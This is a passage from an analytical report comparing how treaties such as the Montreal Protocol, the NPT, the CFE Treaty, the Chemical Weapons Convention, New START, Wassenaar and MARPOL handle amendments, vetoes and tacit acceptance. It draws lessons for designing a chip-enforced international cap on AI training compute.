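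Such a panel would be less independent of governments than the ozone panels. Anyone with the right instruments can measure chemicals in the air, so scientists can check what countries report. At the November 2026 meeting, they described a gap between reported emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, and the levels observed in the atmosphere. A secret training run leaves no such trace, so an AI panel would get much of its information from the companies and governments under regulation, and a party that disliked a proposed cap could dispute the facts more easily.

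### Few tests of loosening

The same vote that tightens a schedule can relax it, so the adjustment procedure offers cautious states no special protection. Little in its history would have troubled those states. In 2018 the parties loosened the HCFC schedule. According to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018), the change allowed limited use in servicing existing fire-protection equipment, making rocket engines and treating burns. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/2* cites the technical panel's finding that these needs would continue, and it encourages the parties to develop alternatives for rocket engines and burn treatment. A revisable agreement should be able to make small corrections like this one.

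No coalition appears to have tried to use an adjustment to bring back a chemical on a large scale. As replacements became cheaper, governments had less to gain from doing so. With a computing cap, the incentive to exceed the limit would probably grow as AI improved. The protocol's record therefore supports letting a qualified majority tighten limits. It is much weaker evidence that A, the most cautious party, could rely on those limits against a majority that wanted to remove them.

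The parties to an AI agreement could still combine the fast procedure with the double majority, and a chip could easily count signatures from two lists. But when a group is very small, the double majority can give each of its members a veto. If D and E, which have the largest AI industries, form one group and A, B and C form the other, a change needs four of the five signatures and a majority of each group. Both D and E must then sign any change, so the proposal to lower the cap after an accident fails because E opposes it.

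If C's industry grows and C joins D and E's group, the same proposal passes, because C and D are now a majority of three. But A and B are now a group of two, so each of them has a veto instead. The protocol's two groups each have dozens of members, so one country changing groups makes little difference. With five parties, how the groups are defined would determine who could block a change, and every government would want to settle that before discussing the cap.

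## Arms control amendments that need every party or a few named states

Under the Montreal Protocol, two thirds of the parties can tighten limits on industrial chemicals for all of them, but governments have kept much closer control over weapons treaties. Four of these treaties give either every party or a few named states a veto over amendments, and states have made serious attempts to amend two of them.

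### Who can block an amendment

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Its original parties, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, must convene an amendment conference if a third of all parties ask for one. Under Article II, printed in the British parliamentary record (Hansard, *HC Deb 25 July 1963 vol 681 c1961*), a majority of all parties must approve an amendment and a majority must then ratify it. Both majorities must include the three original parties. The amendment then binds all parties, including those that voted against it.

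The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and bars its other parties from acquiring nuclear weapons. In return, the five commit to pursuing disarmament. An amendment needs a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The board has 35 members, so more than thirty states have a veto at any one time.

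The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty), which NATO and Warsaw Pact members signed in 1990, limits tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals.

| Treaty | Who must approve an amendment | Who must ratify it | Whom it then binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | A majority, including the three original parties | A majority, including the three original parties | All parties |
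| Non-Proliferation Treaty | A majority, including the five nuclear-weapon states and all parties on the agency's board | The same kind of majority | Parties that ratify |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | A majority, with no party voting against | Every party that voted in favour | All parties |
| CFE Treaty | All parties | All parties | All parties |

The draft AI agreement by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China vetoes over amendments similar to those held by the test ban's three original parties, but amending the test ban also requires a majority of all parties.

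According to an analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists, a state that abstains or stays away from a vote to amend the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty cannot block the amendment but is still bound by it. All parties therefore keep the same obligations. A state can block an amendment by voting no, or by voting yes and then failing to ratify it. A government with doubts thus keeps more power by voting yes than by abstaining, because it can still block the amendment at ratification.

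A single vote against an amendment defeats it, so abstaining is also the only way to oppose one mildly. In the jar experiment by Bouton and colleagues, labeling the mild objection "abstain" made players use the veto far more often.

### The attempt to ban underground tests

By August 1988, Indonesia, Mexico, Peru, Sri Lanka, Venezuela and Yugoslavia had proposed adding underground tests to the partial ban, which would have made it complete. *Unfinished Business*, a history published by the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), traces the initiative to Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators. Over the next two years, the network gathered requests for a conference from a third of the parties. The three original parties then had to convene one, although two of them strongly opposed it.

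The delegates met in New York in January 1991. The Soviet Union supported a complete ban, but the United States and Britain had made clear they would block any amendment on underground testing. Supporters of the ban settled for a decision that kept the subject open. According to the British government's account in Hansard's *HL Deb 27 February 1991 vol 526 c47WA* (1991), the conference's president would hold consultations with a view to resuming the work at an appropriate time. The decision passed by 74 votes to 2, with 19 abstentions, mostly from NATO states. The United States and Britain voted against it but could not veto it because it was procedural.

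That December, 110 states voted for a follow-up resolution, two voted against and 35 abstained, according to the UN General Assembly's *Amendment of the Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1991). Britain had not changed its mind, and its delegate said in a UN debate late that year that it still needed some underground tests to keep its weapons safe, effective and up to date.

Many states wanted to amend the treaty to ban all tests, but the amendment rule let two states block the change. Removing the veto might not have stopped the tests, though. An outvoted United States could have ignored the amendment or left the treaty. Leaving would also have freed it to test in the atmosphere, so the veto protected the partial ban as well as underground testing.

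If chips had enforced the ban, neither way out would have been available, and both governments would have had even more reason to insist on a veto in 1963.

### Going round the veto

Most of the testing states soon paused their tests without an amendment. The Soviet Union declared a moratorium in October 1991 and France in April 1992. The US Congress then forced a nine-month moratorium on a reluctant president by attaching it to a spending bill. Britain tested its weapons in Nevada, so the American halt stopped British tests too. A veto is worth less to a government that depends on another country's facilities, as a state would if it trained its models in a neighbour's data centres.

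UNIDIR describes the open conference as useful leverage for its president and other non-aligned diplomats. But it also gives weight to French elections, protests in Kazakhstan, evidence of radioactive leaks and the end of the Cold War. Any of these may have mattered more than the conference, which could not amend the treaty.

Governments then negotiated the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty as a new agreement. In August 1996 India blocked the text at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Powers Vow to Surmount India’s Veto of Test Ban* reported that supporters would probably take it to the UN General Assembly instead, where no state has a veto. They did, and governments began signing the treaty that September.

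The new treaty also gave individual states a veto, this time over its entry into force. It takes effect only when all 44 states listed in Annex 2, including India, the United States and China, have ratified it (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 1996). Thirty years later, the treaty is still not in force, so nobody has used its amendment rule.

With chip enforcement, parties could get round a veto this way only to tighten the limits. If E blocked a lower cap, A, B, C and D could sign a separate agreement and put a stricter policy on their own chips, provided the design let owners add restrictions. But if A blocked a higher cap, a new agreement among the other four would not change which signatures the chips required.

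### Two changes to the CFE Treaty

An amendment to the CFE Treaty takes effect only when every party has approved and ratified it, according to the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists. The treaty set equal limits for two groups of states, which matched NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Dunay judges in *Either Bring the Adapted CFE Treaty into Force or Do Not* that it was already outdated when governments signed it in November 1990. Within a little over a year, both the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had dissolved.

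The first change succeeded. The treaty limited how many weapons Russia could keep on its northern and southern flanks, and Russia, at war in Chechnya, missed the November 1995 deadline to comply. In May 1996 the parties agreed to shrink the flank zone. *CFE 'Flank' Accord Enters into Force; Senate Warns Russia on Deployments* reports that from 1999 Russia could keep 1,800 tanks in the area of the old zone instead of 1,300, and 3,700 armoured combat vehicles instead of 1,380. Every party ratified the change, and it took effect on 15 May 1997.

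The unanimity rule therefore did not prevent a substantial loosening, even though Norway and Turkey did not want more Russian forces near them. They and the other parties refused to abolish the flank limits but accepted weaker ones. A veto would have gained them little, since Russia was already over the old limits and a veto would not have removed any tanks. Chips that blocked violations would have strengthened the cautious states' position, because Russia could not have exceeded the limits first and bargained afterwards.

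The parties also put part of the change into effect early. Extra inspections and protection against any increase in Russian deployments in the zone began at once, according to an American government statement published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. The redrawn map could not take effect until all parties had approved. An AI agreement could do the same with a package that raised the cap and strengthened monitoring. The stronger monitoring would start immediately, and the higher cap would wait until the last approver signed.

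The second change, which all 30 parties signed at a summit in Istanbul on 19 November 1999, was much larger. It replaced the limits on the two groups with national and territorial ceilings, required a host country's consent to foreign forces, and allowed more European states to join. Under Article 31 of the text, published by the OSCE, the European security organisation that held the summit, the agreement could enter into force only after every party ratified it. Only Belarus (in 2000), Kazakhstan (in 2003) and Russia (in 2004) completed the process, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999).

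At the same summit, Russia had made political promises to withdraw forces from Moldova and Georgia. NATO members would not ratify until Russia kept those promises and met its flank limits. Russia replied that the promises were unrelated to the treaty.

By the end of 2001, Russia reported that its flank forces were within the new limits, and it had removed its treaty-limited weapons from Moldova. But about 2,500 Russian troops and some 42,000 tons of old ammunition remained there, and Dunay knew of only six trainloads of ammunition that had left by December 2002. Georgia warned that its parliament would reject the adapted treaty unless Russia kept its promises.

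When the Russian parliament approved ratification in 2004, it accused NATO members of inventing pretexts for delay and complained that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, where NATO might station forces, lay outside the treaty. In July 2007 President Putin signed a decree suspending Russia's participation, effective 150 days after Russia notified the other parties, as Dawn's *Russia pulls out of key arms treaty* (2007) reported. Russia completed its formal withdrawal on 7 November 2023, according to TASS (2023), the Russian state news agency. The United States then announced in the White House's *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension* (2023) that it would suspend its obligations from 7 December.

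### The rule or the quarrel

A weaker voting rule would probably not have saved the adapted treaty. All 19 countries then in NATO withheld ratification, so at most 11 of the 30 parties could have ratified, five short of a simple majority. If the new terms had bound only the states that ratified them, as amendments to the Montreal Protocol do, they would have limited Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan while NATO's forces stayed under the old rules. The flank change had passed within a year under the same requirement, but most of the parties now thought ratification would reward Russia for keeping troops where its neighbours did not want them.

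The unanimity rule still affected the dispute, because either Georgia or Moldova could have blocked the new terms even if NATO had given way. The rule also kept the 1990 limits in force until every party agreed to change them, and Russia had more reason than NATO to dislike those limits. Since Russia could not change the existing terms, it stopped applying them.

If chips had enforced those limits, Russia could not have suspended them by decree, and NATO could have withheld its approval for longer. Requiring signatures would not have settled the dispute, because a chip can verify whether an approver has signed, but not whether it is refusing because of the limits themselves or because of troops in a third country.

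### Legislatures as further veto holders

A government that votes for an amendment may still be unable to ratify it. The US Constitution requires the consent of two thirds of the senators present for a treaty, so if all 100 attend, 34 can block one. On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which President Clinton supported, by 51 votes to 48, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*. Because the United States is one of the 44 listed states, the treaty could not enter into force for any country without US ratification. Clinton continued the US moratorium on nuclear testing despite the vote.

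A legislature can also attach conditions to its consent. The Senate approved the CFE flank change unanimously on 14 May 1997, the day before it took effect, but required the president to certify that NATO did not read the change as permission to station forces in a country without its consent, and to submit yearly reports on compliance. It also required him to send the Senate any agreement that added parties to a separate treaty, the 1972 treaty on missile defences. In a statement, Clinton welcomed the Senate's approval but objected to at least seven of the conditions (Acronym Institute, 1997).

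These extra vetoes reduce the chance of amendment most when every party must agree. Suppose each of five governments supports a change with probability 0.9, each legislature then approves it with the same probability, and all these decisions are independent. Adding the legislatures lowers the chance of success from 59% to 35% if all five parties must ratify, and from 92% to 76% if four are enough. A government could consult its legislature before voting, which would reduce late refusals but not the number of people who have to be persuaded.

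Legislatures don't always protect the existing terms. Congress imposed the 1992 moratorium after two American presidents had resisted a complete test ban. An AI agreement could require legislative approval only for loosening the cap. This would keep the second check where cautious states most want it and let governments tighten the cap quickly after an accident. E would object that its parliament had lost its say over cuts that could idle its data centres.

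### Leaving the bargain alone

Those who want amendment to be difficult can cite the NPT, whose text has not changed since it entered into force in 1970 and which now has 191 parties. Both the five nuclear-weapon states and the states without nuclear weapons know that a majority cannot create a sixth nuclear-weapon state or set a date for the five to disarm. If each review had reopened this bargain, some governments might have kept the option of building a bomb.

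For decades the parties also changed how they carried out the treaty without amending its text. They meet every five years to review it, and in 1995, 2000 and 2010 they agreed on further decisions by consensus. The test ban treaty was one result of pressure at these meetings. American and Russian limits on long-range nuclear weapons changed through a series of separate treaties, which Finke traces from START in 1991 to New START in 2010. Each new treaty needs fresh consent, and nothing has replaced New START since it expired.

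The NPT's amendment rule explains only part of why nuclear weapons did not spread further. Many states had their own reasons not to want them, and governments that rejected the treaty could stay outside it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty's endurance is therefore better evidence that its members could rely on its terms than that the difficulty of amending it kept nuclear weapons from spreading.

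Adaptation through review conferences has also stalled. The NPT review conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row without an agreed outcome. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, concluded that there was no consensus and did not put the draft forward. Russia had blocked agreement in 2022 and the United States in 2015, each over a different dispute.

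The failed document would have changed little. It had shrunk from 13 pages to eight, and the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their other disagreements, had worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists some of the passages that were removed or weakened, including those on a successor to New START and on human control over nuclear weapons.

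The United States then proposed adopting only the paragraphs on improving the review process. Russia, China and Iran blocked that as well, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). In 1991, a majority could vote to keep the test ban on the agenda over the objections of two veto holders. The 2026 conference sought consensus even on procedure, so any party could block a decision. The informal route avoided ratification, but it gave more states a veto than the formal amendment rule does.

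The NPT remains fully in force after these failures, which is what a hard amendment rule should achieve. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) finds that states still voice strong support for the treaty but do too little to carry it out. A treaty whose text nobody can weaken may still lose some of its value if the parties stop meeting their obligations.

How relevant this record is to an AI agreement depends on the agreement's terms. The NPT's central rule is a plain prohibition, and better technology does not change what it means to have no nuclear weapons. The CFE Treaty relied on numerical limits and zones that political change made obsolete almost at once, and better algorithms would similarly make a cap on training compute obsolete. The next NPT review conference is due in 2031, and its five-year review cycle would be too slow for such a cap.

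## Technical changes to arms control terms without ratification

Governments that insist on a veto over the main terms of an arms control treaty may still accept an easier procedure for changing its details. The Chemical Weapons Convention has such a procedure, and so did New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until February 2026. When a treaty has two procedures, someone has to decide which one each proposal should follow. That decision would be especially hard in an AI agreement, because a compute threshold is a central term of the agreement even though it is only a single number in a settings file.

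### Two procedures in one treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 with 193 parties, is very difficult to amend. Under Article XV, a third of the parties must first ask for a conference. As in the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, a majority must then vote in favour with none against, and every party that voted in favour must ratify the amendment.

Administrative or technical changes to the annexes need no ratification. They go through the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention:

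1. A party sends its proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who has 60 days to evaluate the consequences.
2. The OPCW's Executive Council, on which 41 parties sit, recommends adoption or rejection within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. The recommendation stands unless a party objects within another 90 days.
4. If a party objects, the conference of all parties decides at its next session.
5. An approved change binds every party 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the Council or the conference chooses another period.

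One objection can therefore delay a technical change but can't stop it. The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria*, an analysis of a later dispute, explains that when the conference votes on a matter of substance, the chair first waits 24 hours and seeks consensus, after which two thirds of the parties voting yes or no can decide. In April 2021, 87 of the 193 parties were able to impose sanctions on Syria because only 15 voted against and the rest abstained or did not take part.

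Under Article XV, all changes to the lists of chemicals follow the easier procedure. Changes to the annex's rules on challenge inspections and to some of the rules on confidentiality can never follow it. For the rest of the annexes, the Council considers whether a proposal is technical, and the conference makes the final decision if a party objects.

### The first change to the list

On 4 March 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter Yulia were poisoned with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. A second exposure nearby that June killed a woman. The agent was not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists. Using it as a weapon was still illegal, because the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. But listing a chemical on Schedule 1 also requires states to declare it and submit to verification, under rules that Costanzi Research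 describes as particularly stringent.

Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1, and Russia then proposed adding five. Both proposals covered the Salisbury agent. The dates below come mainly from the decisions printed in the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023). The numbers in brackets are days since each proposal.

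| Step | Joint proposal | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 16 October 2018 (0) | 29 November 2018 (0) |
| Director-General's evaluation | 14 December 2018 (59) | 29 January 2019 (61) |
| Council's decision | In favour, 14 January 2019 (90) | Not adopted, 25 February 2019 (88) |
| Objection | By Russia, 9 April 2019 (175) | By Burundi, 9 April 2019 (131) |
| Revised text | None | 24 September 2019 (299) |
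| Adoption by the conference | 27 November 2019 (407) | 27 November 2019 (363) |
| Notice to all parties | 10 December 2019 (420) | 10 December 2019 (376) |
| Entry into force | 7 June 2020 (600) | 7 June 2020 (556) |

According to daily reports from the meeting in the CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), many delegations accepted four of the five chemical families Russia had proposed but doubted that the fifth met the criteria for Schedule 1. After the two objections sent both proposals to the conference, Russia held talks with the three other sponsors and revised its text. The conference then adopted both proposals together by consensus. According to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, Russia dropped its opposition once the others had accepted its alternative additions.

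If nobody had objected to the joint proposal, it would have passed in mid-April 2019 and could have taken effect around 11 October. Russia's objection therefore delayed it by about eight months. The objection also gave the other sponsors a reason to settle with Russia, so even a power to delay provided some bargaining leverage.

Russia had good reason to settle too, because the other parties could have outvoted it. They had already outvoted it in June 2018, and the day after the list changed they adopted the OPCW's budget by 106 votes to 19, with Russia and China against. The Montreal Protocol's parties appear never to have voted on an adjustment. But Russia also wanted its own chemicals on the list, so it might have accepted the same deal under a stricter rule.

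This is also a single case. Xinhua's *Chemical Weapons Convention Annex to be amended for 1st time* (2019) quotes the Director-General as confirming that nobody had updated the annex before, although the convention was 22 years old.

Even the easier procedure took 600 days from proposal to binding rule, and it would still have taken almost a year without the objection. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in computing needs, which would amount to a sixfold fall over 600 days. The delay did limited harm in the Novichok case because the attack was already illegal, but a cap on training compute that is too high permits dangerous runs until the parties lower it.

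A rule may also become binding before a state is ready to apply it. The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gives 7 June 2020 as the binding date for all parties, but the Canadian publication gives 5 February 2021 for Canada. Article XV allows no separate date for one country, so the later date may reflect changes to Canadian law.

### A new power without an amendment

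In June 2018, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention gave the OPCW the task of identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria. They did so by an ordinary decision, which passed 82 to 24 over Russia's opposition. Until then, OPCW investigators could establish that chemical weapons had been used there, but had no mandate to say who was responsible. A joint inquiry with the United Nations had done that until Russia vetoed its renewal in November 2017.

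Seventeen months later, delegates were still arguing about whether that decision was legitimate. China, Iran, Russia and Syria opposed it, and some critics objected that the parties had not reached consensus. Nigeria suggested that the parties should have used the amendment procedure. Western governments replied that the decision followed the convention's rules.

An amendment would have failed if even one party had voted against it. A rule that strict gives a majority a strong reason to present the change it wants as something other than an amendment. The result in this case may well have been good, since a state that uses chemical weapons will never vote to have investigators name it. But states that had relied on the amendment rule to prevent new powers learned that two thirds of those voting could create one.

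### New START's commission

New START had three legally binding parts: a treaty, a protocol with more detailed rules, and technical annexes (NTI, *New START Treaty*). The two governments could change the protocol and annexes through a joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, provided the changes did not affect "substantive rights or obligations". *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010), from the US State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, describes this arrangement and calls such commissions a well-established practice in arms control.

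The Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 2* (2012) is typical of its work. The treaty already required each side to share telemetric information, the data a missile transmits in flight, for some of its test launches. On 7 February 2012, the American and Russian delegations in Geneva agreed on how much of this information each side would provide per launch. The agreement made an existing duty more precise, and neither legislature had to approve it.

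Because the treaty had only two parties, both had to consent to every change. The commission's power affected who had to consent within each country. An amendment would have gone back to the US Senate, but the commission's delegations could agree on a technical change by themselves. The officials who wanted a change would therefore also have decided whether it counted as technical.

This arrangement worried some Americans when the Senate was considering New START. Ford (2010), in *“New START” and Missile Defense*, discussed the commission alongside a larger dispute over whether the treaty would restrict American missile defences. Negotiators had reached agreements on missile defence in an earlier commission, the Standing Consultative Commission of the 1972 treaty on missile defences, in September 1997. Three years later, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, Russia's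 parliament refused to let START II, another treaty on nuclear weapons, take effect until the United States ratified those agreements. START II never entered into force.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, after one five-year extension. The treaty itself set its duration, which the commission had no power to change.

### Export lists that change by consensus

The Wassenaar Arrangement requires consensus even for small technical changes to its common lists of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses, including electronics and computers. Each member applies the lists through its own export laws. The arrangement is an informal group of 42 states, founded in 1996, that includes the United States, Russia and Ukraine, but not China.

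Russia has used the consensus rule to veto new entries. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reported in June 2026 that Wassenaar had failed to adopt several major additions since 2022. The other members can't easily remove Russia, because the group has no expulsion procedure and, according to an analysis quoted by WorldECR (2024), Russia would not vote for its own removal.

Consensus still allows less controversial changes, both to tighten and to loosen controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports updated entries for lasers, cameras and parachutes. Members also removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance.

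Like-minded members have bypassed the veto by adopting blocked controls in their own laws. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* dates the first of these national controls to 2024 and describes a framework the US Commerce Department introduced that September to coordinate them. In May 2025, all EU members told the European Commission that they had accepted commitments beyond the agreed lists. The EU's new list took effect 176 days later, on 15 November. According to Mondaq, it covered quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and integrated circuits for advanced computing.

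In September 2026 the European Commission announced an update to its export controls that adds more advanced computing chips and equipment for making and inspecting the masks used in chip production (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*, 2026). The update took effect on 20 November (AEB, *Check your material master*). SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* finds that a growing number of states have adopted controls that members first discussed at Wassenaar. The group still meets, with its next plenary due in December 2026, but the United States participates less than it did. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to the group's meetings.

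The Union could act quickly because the Commission may update the list without new legislation, though the European Parliament and the Council have two months to object. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) describes the list as implementing internationally agreed controls. Yet the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* notes that the list now also addresses risks on which the international groups could not agree unanimously. The Union has thus used a procedure for copying agreed lists to extend them. The regulation reconciles this with its description of the list by stating that the Union's members accepted the new commitments "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement".

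Parallel lists work because each government controls its own exports. Russia is not a leading supplier of advanced chipmaking equipment, so its refusal leaves few gaps in the controls. In an AI agreement, the state that blocks a lower cap could easily have one of the largest AI industries. The other states could restrict their own chips, but the training runs that worried them most would continue.

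### Who decides what is technical

Each of the procedures for technical changes leaves this decision to a different body:

| Terms | Who decides that a change is technical | Who can stop the change |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention annexes | The conference, if a party objects | More than a third of the parties voting |
| New START protocol and annexes | The two delegations together | Either government |
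| European export control list | The European Commission | The European Parliament or the Council |

Suppose the five parties of the earlier examples require all five signatures for substantive changes and three for technical ones. C, D and E want to raise the cap from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations. If three parties can also decide what counts as technical, they can call the increase a technical recalibration and pass it over the objections of A and B. If all five must agree that a change is technical, A can block the increase, but E can also call a security repair substantive and delay it until E wins a concession.

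A two-thirds requirement, like the convention's, would mean that four of the five parties had to agree. A and B could then keep the increase in the slower procedure, and no party could hold up a repair alone. But four parties could still label a substantive change technical over the fifth's objection, which would make the fifth party's veto nearly useless. To prevent this, the agreement would have to name the terms that can never be changed through the easier procedure, as Article XV does for challenge inspections.

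Chips could enforce a list of changes allowed without ratification. Petrie and Aarne's separate signature thresholds already require the guarantee processor to check which settings an update changes and whether the new values are within range. But the processor can't determine what effect those changes will have, and an update can weaken a cap without changing its numerical value.

The European export list shows how much depends on the unit of measurement. It rates computers by adjusted peak performance, which counts additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits. AI developers mostly train models with shorter numbers, often of 16 or 8 bits, so this measure misses much of what makes a chip useful to them. Two invented updates to a cap of 10²⁶ operations show the same effect:

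- The chips used to count every operation as one, and now count an 8-bit operation as half. A developer that uses only 8-bit numbers can perform 2 × 10²⁶ operations under the same cap.
- The chips used to add up all training on a model over 90 days, and now add it up over 30. A developer that trains in three stages can perform 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

Engineers could have good reasons to count an 8-bit operation as less than a 16-bit one, since it does less work, or to shorten the period over which chips add up operations, since that might prevent unrelated jobs from counting as one run. But if the agreement required five signatures to change the limit and only three to change how chips count, parties C, D and E could get most of what they wanted without A or B.

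One remedy is to require as many signatures to change the counting rules as to change the cap. Another is to classify updates by their effects. The parties could agree on a large set of sample training runs and test each update on them before signing it. An update would count as technical only if the chips allowed and refused the same sample runs as before. A sample run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ 8-bit operations would reveal the first of the two changes above, because the old version would refuse it and the new one would allow it.

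Such a test would catch only the effects its designers thought to include. It would also misclassify some real repairs. If a fault let certain forbidden runs through, fixing it would change the test results, and a state whose companies had been exploiting the fault could insist on the slower procedure. The parties might therefore need a separate rule for changes that restore the chips' originally intended function, and someone to judge what that function was.

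Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention in support of letting a technical body change the thresholds in their draft treaty. The precedent fits the lower threshold, 10²² operations, better than the cap of 10²⁴. When the convention's parties add a chemical to a list, they change what states must declare and let inspectors check, but the ban on chemical weapons stays the same. The lower threshold is similar because it determines which runs need approval and monitoring. The cap defines the ban, so changing it would change what is prohibited.

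An AI agreement could follow the convention more closely by banning dangerous models in general terms and using compute thresholds only to decide which runs to inspect. The parties could then adjust the thresholds by the easier procedure without changing what they had banned. A chip can check whether a run exceeds a threshold, but inspectors and governments would have to enforce the ban itself, because nobody yet knows how to make a chip recognise a dangerous model.

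## Agreements in which silence or expiry decides

A technical change to the Chemical Weapons Convention goes through if no party objects in time. Under such a procedure, the effect of governments doing nothing can matter as much as the number of votes required. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues has no end date, so a veto over changes protects its existing terms. If Finke's five-year plan required every party to approve an extension, any one party could let its terms expire by withholding approval.

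### Silence as consent in shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, began to count silence as consent because waiting for active consent had failed. Its early treaties usually required two thirds of the parties to accept an amendment before it took effect. Governments adopted amendments to the 1960 treaty on safety at sea between 1966 and 1973, but according to IMO's *Conventions*, none received enough acceptances. Governments included all of them in a new treaty in 1974, so the obstacle was probably inertia rather than opposition. The new treaty introduced tacit acceptance for most of its technical parts, and amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

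MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, uses the same method for its technical annexes. The text of its Article 16, in acts.co.za's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act, 1986*, sets out these steps:

1. The IMO circulates a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. Two thirds of the parties present and voting adopt the amendment.
3. An objection period of at least ten months begins. The amendment fails if a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
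4. Otherwise, the amendment takes effect six months later for every party except those that have rejected it or declared that they must first approve it expressly.

The meeting can instead choose explicit acceptance when it adopts an amendment. Two thirds of the parties, together holding at least half of the world's tonnage, must then accept the amendment, and it binds only the parties that accept it.

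Tacit and explicit acceptance require almost the same number of states to stop a change. With 105 parties, 35 objections defeat an amendment under tacit acceptance, and 36 missing acceptances hold it up under explicit acceptance. But suppose 60 parties accept an amendment, 15 reject it and 30 never reply, and neither side's tonnage decides the matter. The amendment takes effect under tacit acceptance and binds 90 parties, while under explicit acceptance it is ten acceptances short and binds nobody.

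A party that rejects a MARPOL amendment isn't bound by it, unlike a party outvoted on an adjustment to the Montreal Protocol. But rejecting the amendment often makes little practical difference. Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero* explains that even ships that dock in countries outside MARPOL have to comply, since they would otherwise lose the safety certificates that insurers and banks require.

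Chips could implement tacit acceptance by installing an update that takes effect ten months later unless enough parties sign objections. Owners could block objections from reaching their chips, just as they could block a veto, but they would have a reason to do so only if the update loosened a limit. Tacit acceptance would therefore be safer for tightening limits than for loosening them, provided that short licences stop owners from refusing to install the update.

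### The dispute over the net-zero rules

Tacit acceptance worked well for amendments that few governments cared about. In April 2025, IMO members approved a much more ambitious measure, the Net-Zero Framework, which would set a global standard for marine fuel and charge ships $100 or $380 per tonne of excess carbon dioxide, depending on how far they missed their targets. Dialogue Earth gives the vote as 63 to 16, with 24 abstentions. The framework was to become part of MARPOL after a second vote at a special session that October.

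The United States had stayed away in April but came in October and proposed that the framework require explicit acceptance. Climate Home News (2025) reports that just over 20 governments, most of them dependent on oil, supported this and that a larger group opposed it. The American negotiator argued that tacit acceptance did not suit such significant measures. Brazil's negotiator replied that explicit acceptance "simply does not work" because national ratification is complicated and slow. Denmark's negotiator said the change would amount to rejecting the framework. The session's chair, Harry Conway, twice ruled that a clear majority wanted tacit acceptance, but after half an hour of further protests he gave way and sent the question to a working group.

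The choice between tacit and explicit acceptance was decisive because the framework's drafters had assumed tacit acceptance and set some deadlines immediately after the minimum period of 16 months. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipping industry association BIMCO, points out that with explicit acceptance, some requirements might have applied retroactively, if the framework took effect at all. BIMCO adds that the meeting came close to voting on the procedure but never did, so it set no precedent.

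Saudi Arabia instead moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. China, India and Kenya, which had voted for the framework in April, supported the delay. If the same 106 governments had voted on adoption, 36 votes against would have defeated it. However, some governments that wanted a delay did not oppose the framework, and some developing countries first wanted to know how the IMO would distribute the money.

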